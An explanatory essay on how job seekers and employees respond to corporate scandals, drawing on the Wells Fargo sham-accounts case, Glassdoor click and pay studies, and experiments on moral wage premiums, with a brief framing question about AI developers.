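# How employees and job seekers respond to employer scandals, and whether this restrains AI developers

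## How applicants and employees can penalize a firm

A company whose misconduct becomes public may face fines, lost customers or a lower share price. Applicants and employees may also penalize it. Some applicants look elsewhere, some recruits hold out for more money, some employees resign, and some stay and object. These responses may or may not hurt an employer enough to change its behavior, and the same is true for companies that develop advanced AI, which depend on a small number of researchers with offers from rivals.

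Wells Fargo, one of the biggest US banks, is a useful case because its scandal is well documented. On September 8, 2016, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2016), a federal regulator, fined the bank $100 million for secretly opening accounts in customers' names. The bank paid another $85 million to two other authorities. By the bank's own analysis, employees trying to meet sales targets had opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards that customers may not have authorized.

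A teller looking for a new job that autumn might click on openings at Bank of America and Citi but, after reading the news, skip the one at Wells Fargo. *Firm Reputation and the Labor Market* (2019) is an attempt to measure this choice.

It uses clicks on openings at Bank of America, Citi and J.P. Morgan to measure interest in banking jobs, and tracks how often the same people also click on openings at Wells Fargo. Clicks and applications fell across Wells Fargo and four other companies with scandals. But Tim Sloan, who had become the bank's chief executive a month after the fine, said of recruiting in spring 2017, "It really hasn't had any sort of impact," according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo’s CEO*. The paper and Sloan may both be right, since a bank with 273,000 employees can lose some clicks and still fill its jobs.

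A recruit who still applies may ask for more pay. The extra pay a worker requires to work for a firm whose conduct they object to is called a moral wage premium. Wells Fargo raised wages for its lowest-paid workers in January 2017, but as part of an overhaul meant to weaken the incentives for bad behavior. Someone comparing only pay before and after the scandal could easily mistake that raise for extra pay the bank had to offer because of its damaged reputation.

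The bank's financial advisers, who worked in a separate business from the branches, had better prospects elsewhere because rival brokerages wanted them. Within weeks the recruiter Danny Sarch told ThinkAdvisor (2016), a trade publication, that some were "outright angry" and that some had begun to interview. By the end of June 2018 their number had fallen from 15,086 to 14,226, or about 6%, according to ThinkAdvisor's *When Will Wells Fargo's Scandals End?* (2018). Sarch attributed the decline to the bank's tainted name. The bank attributed it to retirements, saying that its adviser force had shrunk by 301 over the latest twelve months and that 259 advisers had retired. Sloan also pointed to ten-year agreements, dating from the takeover of the brokerage A.G. Edwards, that had just matured. The retirement figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because 259 is a gross count while 301 is a net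 change that also depends on how many other advisers left and how many joined.

Employees can also object within the firm. In NPR's *Workers Say Wells Fargo Unfairly Scarred Their Careers* (2016), Jeremy, a former banker in a Los Angeles branch, says he refused to take part in the abuses from 2005, showed his manager printouts of suspicious sales, and told a district manager in 2007. By his account, the bank let him choose in late 2008 between resigning and facing an investigation for opening unauthorized accounts himself, and he resigned. The bank then wrote on his U5, a record that other banks check before hiring, that he had admitted to the offense, which he says was false. He was out of work for six months. Wells Fargo told NPR that it was investigating such claims of retaliation.

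### Scandal, exit and voice

Insiders can respond to misconduct before it becomes a scandal, as Jeremy did years ahead, while applicants can respond only to what has become public. A scandal is the public revelation of a firm's alleged or proven misconduct, which can come long after the misconduct itself. Wells Fargo admitted in a 2020 settlement that top managers of its branch business knew of the practices as early as 2002, according to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*. The Los Angeles Times exposed some of them in 2013, and the national scandal followed in 2016.

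A labor-market sanction is harm to a firm that results from applicants or employees responding to its misconduct. The two main kinds of response are exit and voice, terms from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving an employer, or declining to join it, because of its conduct, so the teller who skips the job posting and an adviser who leaves for a rival in disgust both exit. Voice means trying to change an employer's conduct from within by objecting, petitioning, striking or reporting it. Jeremy used voice, but his resignation is a doubtful case of exit because he says the bank forced it.

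According to *Employee Voice Before Hirschman*, Hirschman's formal theory of voice concerned consumers, and Freeman and Medoff were the first to apply his ideas to employees, in 1984. Hirschman assumed that people generally lose nothing by exiting, unless they feel loyalty, and that voice takes time and effort. That fits a shopper who changes brands, but an employee usually needs another job first and may give up pay or seniority to take it. Exit is therefore easiest for people who already have good offers.

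### Penalties from other sources

Wells Fargo was penalized heavily for the sham accounts, but mostly in ways that had little to do with its staff. It was fined $185 million in 2016, and the 2020 settlement added $3 billion. Fortune (2017) reported in January 2017 that customers were opening 40% fewer new checking accounts than a year earlier and submitting 43% fewer credit card applications. But the bank's shares rose on the day the scandal broke, according to a June article in Fortune (2017).

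Dismissals and layoffs are easy to confuse with a penalty imposed by employees, because they appear in the same statistics as resignations. Wells Fargo had dismissed about 5,300 employees over sales practices by the time of its 2016 settlements, and in early 2017 it announced that it would close 400 branches by the end of 2018. A count of everyone who left the bank in those years would include both people who lost their jobs and people who quit in protest. Researchers therefore try to isolate voluntary turnover, meaning departures that employees choose.

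### Four conditions for deterrence

Suppose that some people really do stay away or leave. For their response to work as a sanction that deters misconduct, four things have to be true:

1. The revelation causes the response.
2. The firm bears the cost.
3. The cost exceeds what the misconduct gains.
4. Those who decide connect the cost with the conduct.

Causation is hard to establish from a single company. Sloan said in 2017 that turnover in the retail bank was the lowest he could recall in 30 years, and he credited the changes in pay. The scandal may still have driven some employees away, with other factors outweighing its effect on turnover. Larger samples make this easier to judge. The Tuck School of Business article *Corporate Scandals Increase Employee Turnover, Study Finds* describes how Mark DesJardine and Forrest Briscoe matched LinkedIn job histories with the dates of regulatory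 penalties at 735 large American firms. Voluntary departures rose after penalties, and the leavers tended to join firms in the same industry with cleaner records, a pattern that ordinary job-hopping would not obviously produce.

The second condition depends on who leaves. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors commissioned, found that annual turnover in the branch business stayed at or above 30% from 2011 to 2015, before the national scandal, and peaked at 41%. According to one witness, Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the business, believed that there would always be people willing to work in the branches. A few more resignations among tellers would have done her little harm. Losing advisers does more damage because clients often follow them. One team of three that left in April 2018 had looked after more than $900 million. In *Talent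 loss adds hidden cost to corporate misconduct* (2026), Briscoe makes a similar point about people who work on innovation, whom a firm may lose to its rivals.

The third condition depends on how the gain from misconduct compares with its expected cost. If the wrongdoer keeps the gain either way, misconduct pays on average when the gain exceeds the cost of being discovered multiplied by the probability of discovery. *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?* (Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal, 2018) estimated the gains and costs for executives involved in serious accounting misconduct between 2003 and 2015. The average gain was $10 million and the average cost of discovery was $26.7 million. If only a quarter of cases come to light, as earlier research had suggested, the expected cost is about $6.7 million, which is less than the gain. Even among the executives who were caught,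 25.9% gained more than they lost. These figures omit disgrace and other non-financial penalties, so they somewhat overstate the appeal of misconduct. They also cover executives' own finances, which can differ from the firm's.

Departing employees need not account for all of C. If fines and lost customers are almost enough to deter a firm, departures could make the difference. But they seem to be a small part of the total at most firms. DesJardine and Briscoe estimate that penalties worth 5% of annual revenue lead to replacement costs of up to $10 million at a representative firm. For a company with revenue of only $1 billion, the penalties would be $50 million. The estimate leaves out lost knowledge, which makes up most of some employees' value to a firm.

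Wells Fargo's branch business did not meet the fourth condition for years, although its leaders could see the turnover. An internal report in 2012 noted that voluntary turnover was higher than at other financial companies but well below that of retailers. The leaders thought of their branches as shops, so the comparison with retailers reassured them. Each January, a sales campaign increased both turnover and the number of dubious accounts. Regional managers complained, but one witness said Tolstedt was "scared to death" that ending the campaign would hurt the whole year's sales. The bank announced the end of product sales goals on September 13, 2016, five days after the regulators' settlement, which was too soon for a wave of resignations over the settlement to have forced the decision.

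### Two hard cases

In June 2002 the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted to a $4 billion accounting fraud, and a month later it declared bankruptcy. Nearly 30,000 employees lost their jobs, 17,000 of them in one day (Walsh 2021, *The Trickle-Down Tragedy of Corporate Fraud*). The scandal led to these departures, but the employees did not choose to leave, and dismissing them cut the company's wage bill. Research that Walsh describes found that lower-paid workers suffer most in such cases. Layoffs after a fraud therefore do not count as employees penalizing the firm, however many people leave. They may even discourage employees from penalizing firms in future, if employees learn that exposing a fraud can lead to losing their jobs.

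A resignation is harder to classify when the employee calls it a protest but leaves for higher pay. Suppose an engineer moves to a competitor for 30% more and publishes a letter about her old employer's ethics. The old employer bears the cost of replacing her whatever her reason for leaving. If she would have taken the same offer without the scandal, her departure is ordinary turnover. But if she had ignored recruiters for years and answered one only after reading the news, the scandal caused her to leave and the raise only made leaving easier. Her higher salary alone is not enough to tell which happened.

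Her letter still matters for the fourth condition, because executives who believe it may change their conduct even if she really left for money. The reverse also happens, when someone leaves in disgust but tells the personnel department only about a better offer. That departure hurts the firm, but gives executives no reason to connect it with the misconduct. Public statements are therefore decent evidence of what executives heard, but weaker evidence of why people left.

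### Why employees might care

The simplest motive is that people dislike being part of something they think is wrong. Briscoe's *To Greener Pastures They Go?*, an early version of the turnover research, proposed that violations lead employees to revise their view of the employer and distance themselves from it.

People may also leave to protect their professional standing, because they fear stigma, the loss of pay or job prospects that people suffer for having worked at a scandal-hit firm. Sarch predicted in 2016 that Wells Fargo's advisers would tire of answering clients' questions about the scandal, whatever they thought of it themselves. Research described in the University of Missouri's *Why do top executives leave companies?* found that after a blow to a company's reputation, higher-paid executives were more likely to make an unplanned exit. One of the researchers suggested that these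 executives were preserving their standing in the job market and could find new jobs more easily.

Others act out of fear for the firm's future rather than moral objection. After the auditor Arthur Andersen collapsed in the wake of the Enron fraud, many of its former clients had to correct their accounts, and employees at those clients demanded higher wages because they worried about layoffs. *Another Price of Sloppy Bookkeeping* (Murray, 2023) reports that pay is 0.9% to 2.8% higher at firms in the bottom quarter for financial reporting quality than at firms in the top quarter. The researchers attribute the difference to risk, including the risk that poor measurement will distort bonuses.

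These motives are hard to separate because they often produce the same behavior. *The Economic Consequences of Financial Misreporting* found that after firms correct their accounts, turnover rises and employees hold less of their employer's stock. Employees might sell the stock out of disgust as well as financial fear. Zhou and Makridis (2019), in *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*, found that employees rated their firms lower after financial misconduct on everything from culture to career opportunities, and they consider long-term damage to reputation the likely main cause. Because a damaged reputation can threaten a firm's future, that finding does not isolate a moral response either.

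*Firm Reputation and the Labor Market* excludes accounting fraud and product recalls in order to focus on scandals that reveal little about a firm's finances. In the remaining cases, ratings of culture and values fell while ratings of career opportunities held fairly steady, which counts against fear for the firm's future as the main explanation. The ratings don't show whether people were acting on principle or protecting their professional standing. Employees who left tended to join cleaner firms, but either motive could lead them to do so.

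The difference still matters for deterrence. Employees who worry only about the firm's survival have no reason to leave a firm that prospers through misconduct. Those who worry about their standing have little reason to act before the public learns of the misconduct, and some reason to help hide it. People who mind the conduct itself may object while it is still secret, as Jeremy says he did.

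## Whether job seekers avoid firms after a scandal

In May and June 2017, the Harris Poll surveyed 3,462 American employees for CareerBuilder, a recruitment website. PLANSPONSOR's *Job Candidates Care About Employer Reputation* reports that 71% said they would not apply to a company with bad press. Women were more likely to say so than men (79% compared with 61%).

If 71% of applicants really avoided companies with bad press, recruiters would notice. Harris also surveyed 2,369 hiring and personnel managers, and 26% said that bad publicity had hurt their company's hiring. Of those, 61% reported fewer applications, fewer accepted offers or fewer referrals from staff, or about one in six of all employers surveyed. Many of the other companies presumably had no bad press, so the two sets of answers don't strictly conflict. But it is easy to turn down a hypothetical job with no salary or location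 attached, and "bad press" could mean anything from a customer complaint to a fraud.

People react less when the questions are more concrete. In *Prejudice in the Workplace and Firm Revenue*, Hacamo (2022) showed people real job ads, each with three reviews of the employer. Two were positive. The third was randomly chosen to be positive, very negative about something like favoritism or long hours, or an account of racial prejudice. The account of racism reduced the share of people willing to apply by 12 percentage points, or 14%, and the other negative review reduced it by 6 points. This implies that about 86% were willing to apply when all the reviews were positive, and that roughly three in four still were after reading about racism at the firm. However, one anonymous review is weaker evidence than a national news story, and these people, too, were only answering a survey.

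### Clicks and applications at five firms

The 2019 working paper *Firm Reputation and the Labor Market* studies what job seekers actually did, using records from Glassdoor, a website where people search for jobs and review their employers. The researchers started from the lists of notable business misdeeds that Fortune and other publications compile each year. After they removed accounting fraud, product recalls and smaller firms with little data, eleven scandals between July 2013 and March 2018 remained. Because the search records began only in mid-2016 and the researchers had an incomplete set, the results on job seekers cover five firms: Wells Fargo (sham accounts), Uber (sexual harassment), United Airlines (abuse of a customer), the credit bureau Equifax (a data breach) and Facebook (misuse of data).

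Clicks on a firm's openings also vary with the season and the state of the industry, so the researchers compared each firm with others in a similar line of business that hired in similar places. They compared Wells Fargo with three other banks, for example, Uber with Airbnb, Lyft and Twitter, and Facebook with Amazon and Google. The conditional click rate is the share of people clicking on an opening at a comparison firm in a given week who also clicked that week on an opening for the same occupation at the firm with the scandal. This rate falls if people who look at software jobs at Lyft stop looking at software jobs at Uber, but it need not change if fewer people want software jobs anywhere.

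Before the scandals, the conditional click rate was 3.9%, and 1.0% of people who clicked on a comparison firm's opening also began an application at the other firm. Glassdoor's records don't show whether they finished it. The table gives the change after a scandal, in percentage points.

| Weeks after the scandal | Clicks, everyone (from 3.9%) | Applications, everyone (from 1.0%) | Clicks, people with advanced degrees (from 4.8%) |
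|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4–7 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| 8–11 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| 12–15 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 16–19 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 20–23 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

Clicks were down 15% and applications 30% in the second month, the low point. Clicks were back to normal after 16 weeks and applications about a month later. If the rest of the year was ordinary, the firms lost roughly 3% of a year's clicks and 7% of a year's applications.

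Clicks fell by 0.5 percentage points, or 11.6% of a 4.3% baseline. The paper's introduction mistakenly gives the fall as "0.05 percentage point", but its tables have the correct number. The 4.3% baseline comes from a stricter comparison that includes only occupations in which the scandal-hit firm was also advertising. This restriction matters because a company in trouble may stop hiring. The fall is slightly larger under the stricter comparison, so a lack of openings probably doesn't explain it. A change in who was searching probably doesn't either, because the researchers also followed people who clicked on the same comparison firm before and after the scandal, and their rate fell from 6.6% to 5.7%.

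Some people did turn away, but the sizes of the drops are uncertain. The average counts each of the five firms equally, although they drew very different amounts of interest. For every 100 clicks on openings at the comparison firms, Uber got about 11 and United about 1. A fall of three points at Uber alone would produce the whole 0.6-point drop in the second month, and the paper's tables don't show the firms separately. Uber's scandal also concerned how it treated its own employees, so people who skipped its openings may have wanted to avoid being harassed. That is a different motive from disapproving of what a bank did to its customers.

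*Caught in the Act*, the later version of Salil Gadgil and Jason Sockin's study, emphasizes job seekers less. Its abstract, as given in Gadgil's CV (2021), no longer mentions clicks and says only that firms "may face more difficulty" in filling vacancies. It also reports unchanged base pay, whereas the 2019 version found a rise. Sockin's CV dates the new version to 2020, and EconPapers' *Details about Jason Sockin*, a publication list last updated in May 2026, includes no journal version. The click results are best treated as a first estimate that nobody has yet confirmed.

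### Slower damage through ratings

Employees' reviews also got worse, and stayed worse for longer. After a scandal, current employees posted 13% more reviews than before and former employees 16% more. In the first three months, the overall rating fell by 0.145 stars out of five compared with ratings at other firms. Ratings for culture and values and for work-life balance fell by about as much. Seven to nine months after the scandal, the overall rating was still down by 0.17 stars, although job seekers' clicks had recovered long before then. The share of reviewers who would recommend the firm to a friend fell from about 56% to 46% within seven months, so the firm could also lose some referrals, which click data don't measure.

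Lower ratings can put applicants off. *Employer Reputation and the Labor Market* (Ma, Sheng and Xie, 2023) tests this using Glassdoor's rounding of scores to one decimal place. A firm that scores 3.451 appears as 3.5 and a firm that scores 3.449 appears as 3.4, though they are about equally good places to work. The paper matches 15,738 employers to their openings on another job site, Dice.com. Firms whose scores were just high enough to round up got about 3% more views per opening and 7% more applications than firms that just missed.

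Ratings in new reviews fall by more than a tenth of a star after a scandal, but the displayed score falls less because it also reflects old reviews. If the score were a plain average, it would drop by a tenth only once about two-thirds of all the firm's reviews dated from after the scandal. The rounding also mattered most for small, private firms and for those with few reviews. Sockin and Sojourner (2023), in *What's the Inside Scoop?*, likewise found that higher ratings brought more applications only to smaller firms. Ratings may matter less for firms like Facebook or Wells Fargo because most people already have a view of them before looking up their stars.

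### Famous firms and clean alternatives

Prior opinions matter in experiments as well. In *Rules of Attraction*, job seekers who were given negative information about a company they had never heard of found it much less attractive and were less inclined to apply. A week later, the effect was still much larger than that of positive information. This is about the worst case for an employer, because the job seekers knew almost nothing else about the company.

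Other researchers tested whether job seekers are more lenient toward a leading firm. They told 299 American job seekers about three invented sports retailers at a job fair, and told some of them that one retailer dominated its market. Some participants then read that all three retailers had caused pollution through their suppliers. This news lowered an ordinary retailer's appeal as an employer from 4.92 to 4.02 on a seven-point scale, but the market leader's only from 4.77 to 4.50. The difference between these declines narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants also judged the leader's ethics less harshly, especially if they were keen to work in the industry.

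In a second experiment, with 506 job seekers, only one retailer had polluted. Its appeal fell much further, from 4.68 to about 3.4, and market leadership no longer gave clear protection, probably because participants could now choose a cleaner employer. When every employer in a field has the same problem, an applicant who objects has to give up the field, and few people will do that over one news story.

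Applicants also disagree about what counts as bad conduct. After the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, some companies announced support for employees who needed an abortion. Clicks on their job openings rose 8% compared with those of similar firms, according to Employee Benefit News' *Companies backing abortion care attract applicants, but culture challenges remain*. Adrjan, Gudell and colleagues (2026), in *We've Got You Covered*, found that applications rose most in Democratic-leaning states and, in states where abortion had become illegal, in jobs held mainly by women. Existing employees became less satisfied, particularly in jobs held mainly by men, and some began to look for work elsewhere. A scandal could easily divide people in the same way, although these announcements weren't scandals and the support was worth money to anyone who might use it. Applicants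 who think the press coverage of a scandal is unfair may welcome having fewer competitors for the job.

### Whether the better applicants stay away

A smaller pool of applicants matters more to a firm if it loses the good ones, and the Glassdoor data suggest that the makeup of the pool does change. In the second month, clicks from people with advanced degrees fell by 27%, compared with 15% for everyone. Among those who had also applied to a comparison firm, and so were seriously looking, clicks fell by 45%, but that figure is inflated because this group's interest had jumped just before the scandals. Measured from a month earlier, the fall is about 31%.

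People with advanced degrees may simply have more job options. Makridis and Zhou, in *Firm Reputation Following Financial Misconduct*, found that employees with less education lowered their ratings of their employers more after financial misconduct. Those employees may have been worried about their jobs, and they already worked at the firms, so they are only loosely comparable to job seekers. Still, the finding fits better with the idea that educated people are freer to act on their objections, and it gives no support to the idea that they object more.

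This evidence doesn't settle whether the firms ended up hiring worse people, because an advanced degree is a crude measure of ability and Glassdoor's search records stop well before anyone gets a job. Two older studies come closer to an answer. Turban and Cable found in 2003 that employers with better reputations attracted more and better applicants, but those employers may also have offered better jobs. Brown and Matsa found in 2016 that distressed financial firms drew fewer and weaker applicants during the Great Recession. But job seekers considering those firms had good reason to fear a layoff, unlike most people considering Facebook in 2018.

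The quality of applicants could fall even if the number of applications does not. Ma and colleagues point out that job seekers may take a high rating as a sign of tough competition, so a well-regarded firm attracts better applicants but not more of them. By the same logic, a scandal might encourage weaker candidates to apply when they would not have done so before.

### Why a long queue hides the loss

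Suppose that a scandal leads 30% of applicants to stay away, as in the worst month in the Glassdoor data. A firm that used to get 200 applications for an opening still gets 140. The effect on hiring depends on how many of the original 200 could do the job well. If each suitable person stays away with a probability of 30%, independently of the others, the chance of losing all *n* of them is 0.3 to the power *n*. That is 30% with one suitable person, 9% with two, and less than one in 100,000 with ten. A firm with many suitable applicants may have to settle for its second choice, but it will almost certainly still hire someone good, and it will never learn who didn't apply. Wells Fargo's chief executive could therefore sincerely say that the scandal had not affected recruiting.

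Hacamo's evidence on shops is consistent with this. He found more than 10,000 reports of racial prejudice among 7 million reviews of large American chains on the job site Indeed, and used phone location data to count visitors to the stores. To isolate the effect of people reading a report, he compared reports posted in busy weeks on the site with those posted in quiet weeks, and reports that narrowly stayed on a company's front page with those that newer reviews had pushed off it. A report that got attention reduced visits to the firm's stores in that city by 3 to 4 percentage points.

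That is a real cost, but it seems to have come from job seekers acting as customers. Reviews that complained of bad management put applicants off in the survey experiment but had no effect on store visits. Hotels also showed little or no decline, though they need staff as much as any other business. Their guests mostly come from out of town and don't read local job reviews. Hacamo notes that a shortage of applicants would probably take longer to affect sales. Store visits also wouldn't show whether managers had to spend more time on hiring. But if losing applicants had quickly damaged these businesses, visits should have fallen at least slightly after the bad-management reviews.

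Having many applicants doesn't protect a firm if the people who stay away are the ones it needs. Suppose only ten of 200 applicants can do the job, and a scandal drives off eight of those ten and nobody else. Applications fall by just 4%, which looks like ordinary variation, but the firm has only two qualified applicants left. This is more likely in specialized work, where few people qualify and most of them have other offers. The firm can still try to win them back by offering higher pay.

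## Whether firms with a bad name must pay more

Some jobs pay more because they are unpleasant. An employer may have to pay its night staff more than its day staff for the same tasks, for example, because few people like working at night. Economists call the difference a compensating wage differential. Adam Smith thought in 1776 that disgrace also raised pay. Actors, opera singers and dancers earned a lot, he wrote, partly because the public looked down on their work. If the prejudice faded, more people would want the jobs and "the competition would quickly reduce the price of their labour."

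Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) turn this idea into a simple model in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*. A worker takes a job if the wage, minus the amounts needed to make up for the effort and for the job's immorality, is at least as good as the alternative. The second amount is the worker's aversion to immoral work multiplied by how immoral the job seems. A firm must pay this amount to hire the worker, so it is the worker's moral wage premium. If a scandal makes a job seem twice as immoral, each worker's premium doubles, but it stays at zero for a worker with no aversion.

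### How scarcity raises the premium

A firm only has to satisfy the people it hires. Suppose that N people are qualified for n identical jobs, and let F(p) be the share of them who would accept a premium of p or less. An offer of p attracts N × F(p) people, and the firm fills its jobs when that number equals n. The premium it has to pay is therefore

p = F⁻¹(n/N)

where F⁻¹ is F in reverse: it takes a share of the workers and gives the premium that would attract that share. If the workers stood in line from the one who minds least to the one who minds most, the firm would have to pay what the nth person asks.

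Suppose the premium workers would require to join a firm with a bad name ranges evenly from $0 to $100,000 a year. To fill 50 jobs from 1,000 qualified workers, the firm can hire the 5% who mind least for a premium of $5,000. If only 100 people are qualified, it needs half of them and has to pay $50,000. The premium is ten times as high, even though people object just as strongly in both cases, because the firm must also hire workers who mind more.

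Some workers probably don't object at all. The last column of this table assumes that 40% don't, and that the premiums of the other 60% are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000.

| Qualified workers | Share needed for 50 jobs | Premium if nearly everyone objects | Premium if 40% don't object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | $5,000 | $0 |
| 200 | 25% | $25,000 | $0 |
| 100 | 50% | $50,000 | $16,667 |
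| 60 | 83% | $83,333 | $72,222 |

The formula assumes that the qualified workers all know about the conduct, do the job equally well and could earn the same elsewhere. It also assumes that the firm fills all 50 jobs and pays everyone the same premium. If it could pay each person only the premium they asked for, the cost in the third column would halve. But if 450 existing employees in the same job insisted on the same raise, a $5,000 premium would cost $2.5 million a year instead of $250,000. The firm could also leave jobs empty or hire less qualified people, in which case the misconduct would still harm it, but the harm wouldn't show up in pay.

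The extra pay a firm with a bad name must offer depends on how strongly the last person it hires objects, so the average objection can be misleading. Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2023) surveyed 300 people for *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, and 52% said they would take a pay cut to work for a more environmentally sustainable firm. The average cut they would accept was almost 20%, or about 10% across the whole sample. The other 48% wouldn't give up any pay. If workers really behaved this way, a firm with a poor environmental record that needed fewer than half of the qualified people could fill its jobs without paying extra.

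Surveys may also exaggerate how much extra pay people would ask for. ERE's *It Pays for a Company to Have a Good Reputation* (2015) describes a survey, sponsored by a recruitment firm, in which 70% said they would join a company with a damaged reputation, but only for a raise of more than 53%. Most people want some raise to change jobs, so not all of that raise is a moral wage premium.

### Steady differences between employers

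Tobacco companies have had a bad name for decades, and some tell their shareholders that it makes recruiting harder. Much of the evidence on pay comes from comparing industries or firms with lasting differences in reputation. Robert Frank found in 1996 that professions and firms with a reputation for low social responsibility paid more. Schneider and colleagues note that such jobs may differ in other ways that also affect pay.

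Their own comparison, which uses Swiss data from 2010 to 2016, has the same weakness but covers more workers. They asked people to rate how moral or immoral industries were and matched the ratings with wages. An industry rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 14.8% more, after adjustments for things like workers' experience and the industry's size. The researchers had picked the industries themselves and worried that they had unconsciously favored ones that fit their theory, so they had assistants who didn't know the research question pick a second set. In that set, the difference was 7.4% with students' ratings and 9.1% with ratings from a broader sample of the population. The industries rated immoral included tobacco wholesaling, weapons manufacturing and lending, and lenders may pay well for many reasons unrelated to morality.

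Krueger and colleagues could rule out more of these other reasons because they had Swedish tax records and, for men, scores from the military's reasoning and personality tests for recruits. They compared men in the same industry and occupation with the same education and test scores. The firm with the best environmental rating in its industry paid about 2% less than its peers, or about 4% less in jobs that exist almost everywhere, such as secretary or lawyer. But few Swedish firms have such ratings, and the 2% gap was no longer statistically significant once they also accounted for the firms' social and governance ratings.

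The gap between whole sectors was larger. Men in the sectors that survey participants considered most sustainable earned 9% to 15% less than similar men elsewhere. To check whether less capable people ended up in greener sectors, the researchers followed workers who had lost their jobs through a bankruptcy or mass layoff. Those who moved to a greener sector earned 6% to 7% less than those who moved to a similar one, and those who moved to a less green sector earned 2% to 5% more. These workers still chose their new sector, so their reasons could account for part of the difference.

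People in greener sectors worked longer hours and took more sick days, so easier work is a less likely explanation for their lower pay. Unmeasured working conditions can also hide a premium for working at a firm with a bad name. Sockin (2021) found that high-paying American firms generally offer better conditions too. If these firms also tend to have good reputations, their high pay could mask a discount that employees accept to work somewhere they admire.

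The Swedish results suggest that workers accept lower wages for admirable work more than they demand higher wages for objectionable work. When the researchers divided sectors into five groups by sustainability, the middle three paid only about 2% to 5% less than the least sustainable group, while the most sustainable paid about 15% less. An ordinary employer may therefore not have to raise wages much if its reputation gets somewhat worse. But after a scandal, an employer with an admired mission could lose its ability to pay less than others, even if nobody comes to see it as worse than average.

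### Experiments on the same job

Experiments can hold the job constant and change only what people know about the employer. Krueger and colleagues report that in Burbano's online experiment, workers asked for 44% less pay for the same job after learning about the employer's social responsibility, and the best performers cared about it most. In a field experiment on hiring by Hedblom, Hickman and List, advertising the work as socially oriented attracted many more applicants, and workers at the socially responsible employer were more productive.

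A 44% discount is far larger than the Swedish gaps, perhaps because giving up money on an online job is easier than living on a much lower salary for years. Both experiments also tested good news about an employer, and people who would accept less to work for an admirable firm may not demand the same amount extra to work for a disreputable one.

Schneider and colleagues tested bad conduct directly in a Zurich laboratory. They put 240 participants into small labor markets, where six workers at a time competed over 15 rounds for jobs writing advice to a client. The client had to pick one of ten options without knowing what each would do. Nine earned the client one Swiss franc and added the price of a child's malaria treatment to a UNICEF donation. The tenth earned the client nothing and took one treatment away. In some markets, the job was to recommend one of the good options. In the others,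 it was to recommend the bad one while assuring the client in writing that it would save the most children.

Pay for honest advice settled near 2.90 francs per piece of work, while dishonest advice paid 2.58 francs more on average. The gap grew over the rounds, even though people who refused the dishonest work could see others earning good money from it. Both jobs took the same effort, so moral objections must have caused the difference.

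The size of the premium is harder to apply to real jobs. Refusing cost the participants only a few francs at a time, which probably made the premium larger than it would be if a salary were at stake. Labor was also scarce in these markets. Each had enough work for all six people, so n/N was close to one and employers couldn't fill their jobs with only the people who minded least. A bank choosing among hundreds of suitable tellers can do that much more easily.

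### Pay after a scandal

Comparing tobacco with teaching can't show whether a firm has to raise pay when a scandal breaks, because the difference between them is a lasting one. Krueger and colleagues studied this using an index of bad news about the environmental, social and governance conduct of about 190 firms a year from 2007 to 2015. After bad news, employees' pay, including bonuses, rose by 6.8%. Adjusting for changes in the value the firm produced made little difference to the result, which makes it less likely that pay rose because the misconduct had been profitable and the firm shared the money with its staff.

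A 6.8% rise is still suspiciously large. It exceeds the steady pay gap between the best-rated firm and its peers, and a single piece of bad news seems unlikely to matter more than a lasting difference in reputation. The figures are for annual earnings, so they would also rise if employees worked longer hours. An expanding firm may also attract more critical press and raise pay at the same time, without the press causing the raises.

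The 2019 Glassdoor study, *Firm Reputation and the Labor Market*, used salary reports from visitors to the site to examine pay at ten firms that had scandals. Five of these firms, including Volkswagen and the drugmaker GlaxoSmithKline, were not in its analysis of clicks. The researchers compared base pay before and after each scandal with pay in the same occupations and years at other firms. Relative to pay at those other firms, base pay rose by 1.4% when each report had equal weight and by 2.7% when each firm had equal weight. Both estimates are statistically weak, since chance alone would produce results this large more than one time in twenty if scandals had no effect on pay. The rise was about 4% in the first calendar year after a scandal and too small to distinguish from zero later.

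Employees with degrees beyond a bachelor's earned 12% to 14% more after a scandal than similar people at other firms. This fits the finding that highly educated job seekers were the most likely to avoid such firms. The result looks statistically strong, but the test compares these employees with colleagues who had no bachelor's degree. Those colleagues' pay appeared to fall by about 5%, which accounts for part of the difference and could be due to chance.

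Most of the firms also had few salary reports. Wells Fargo and Macy's accounted for about 7,100 of the 8,800 reports from after the scandals, leaving about 1,700 for the other eight firms, including only 79 for Facebook. The education results give each firm equal weight within a year, and only some of those 79 people would have had advanced degrees, so a few unusually high salaries could easily have shifted the average.

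Average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise if a firm stops hiring beginners or loses its lower-paid staff. The researchers adjusted for experience, education and occupation, but a star lawyer and a mediocre one can look the same on all three. The mix of people reporting their pay may also have changed. Glassdoor gives fuller access to visitors who contribute something, and reviews increased after the scandals, possibly because more employees were looking for other jobs. If well-paid specialists were the most likely to be job hunting, they may also have submitted more of the salary reports.

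In the study's later version, *Caught in the Act*, Gadgil and Sockin no longer found an overall rise in base pay. Fringe benefits did not change either, and variable pay, such as bonuses, fell by 6%, with the largest cuts for less experienced employees. The abstract no longer mentions a premium for people with advanced degrees. The earlier figures of 2.7% and 12% to 14% are best treated as preliminary results that the researchers later replaced, at least for employees as a whole.

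Bonuses can fall after a scandal even if employees still mind it. Sockin and Sockin found in *Variable Pay and Risk Sharing Between Firms and Workers* that American firms pass setbacks on to employees through variable pay. A scandal that hurts the business could therefore reduce bonuses even while the firm has to offer some recruits more. Some firms may also cut bonuses that encouraged the misconduct.

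Zhou and Makridis found no lasting change in average salaries after financial misconduct became public. In the short run, pay fell for some groups, including young workers and those with little education. Financial misconduct often leaves a firm with legal bills and a lower share price, so the firm may be less able to pay a premium even if recruits want one.

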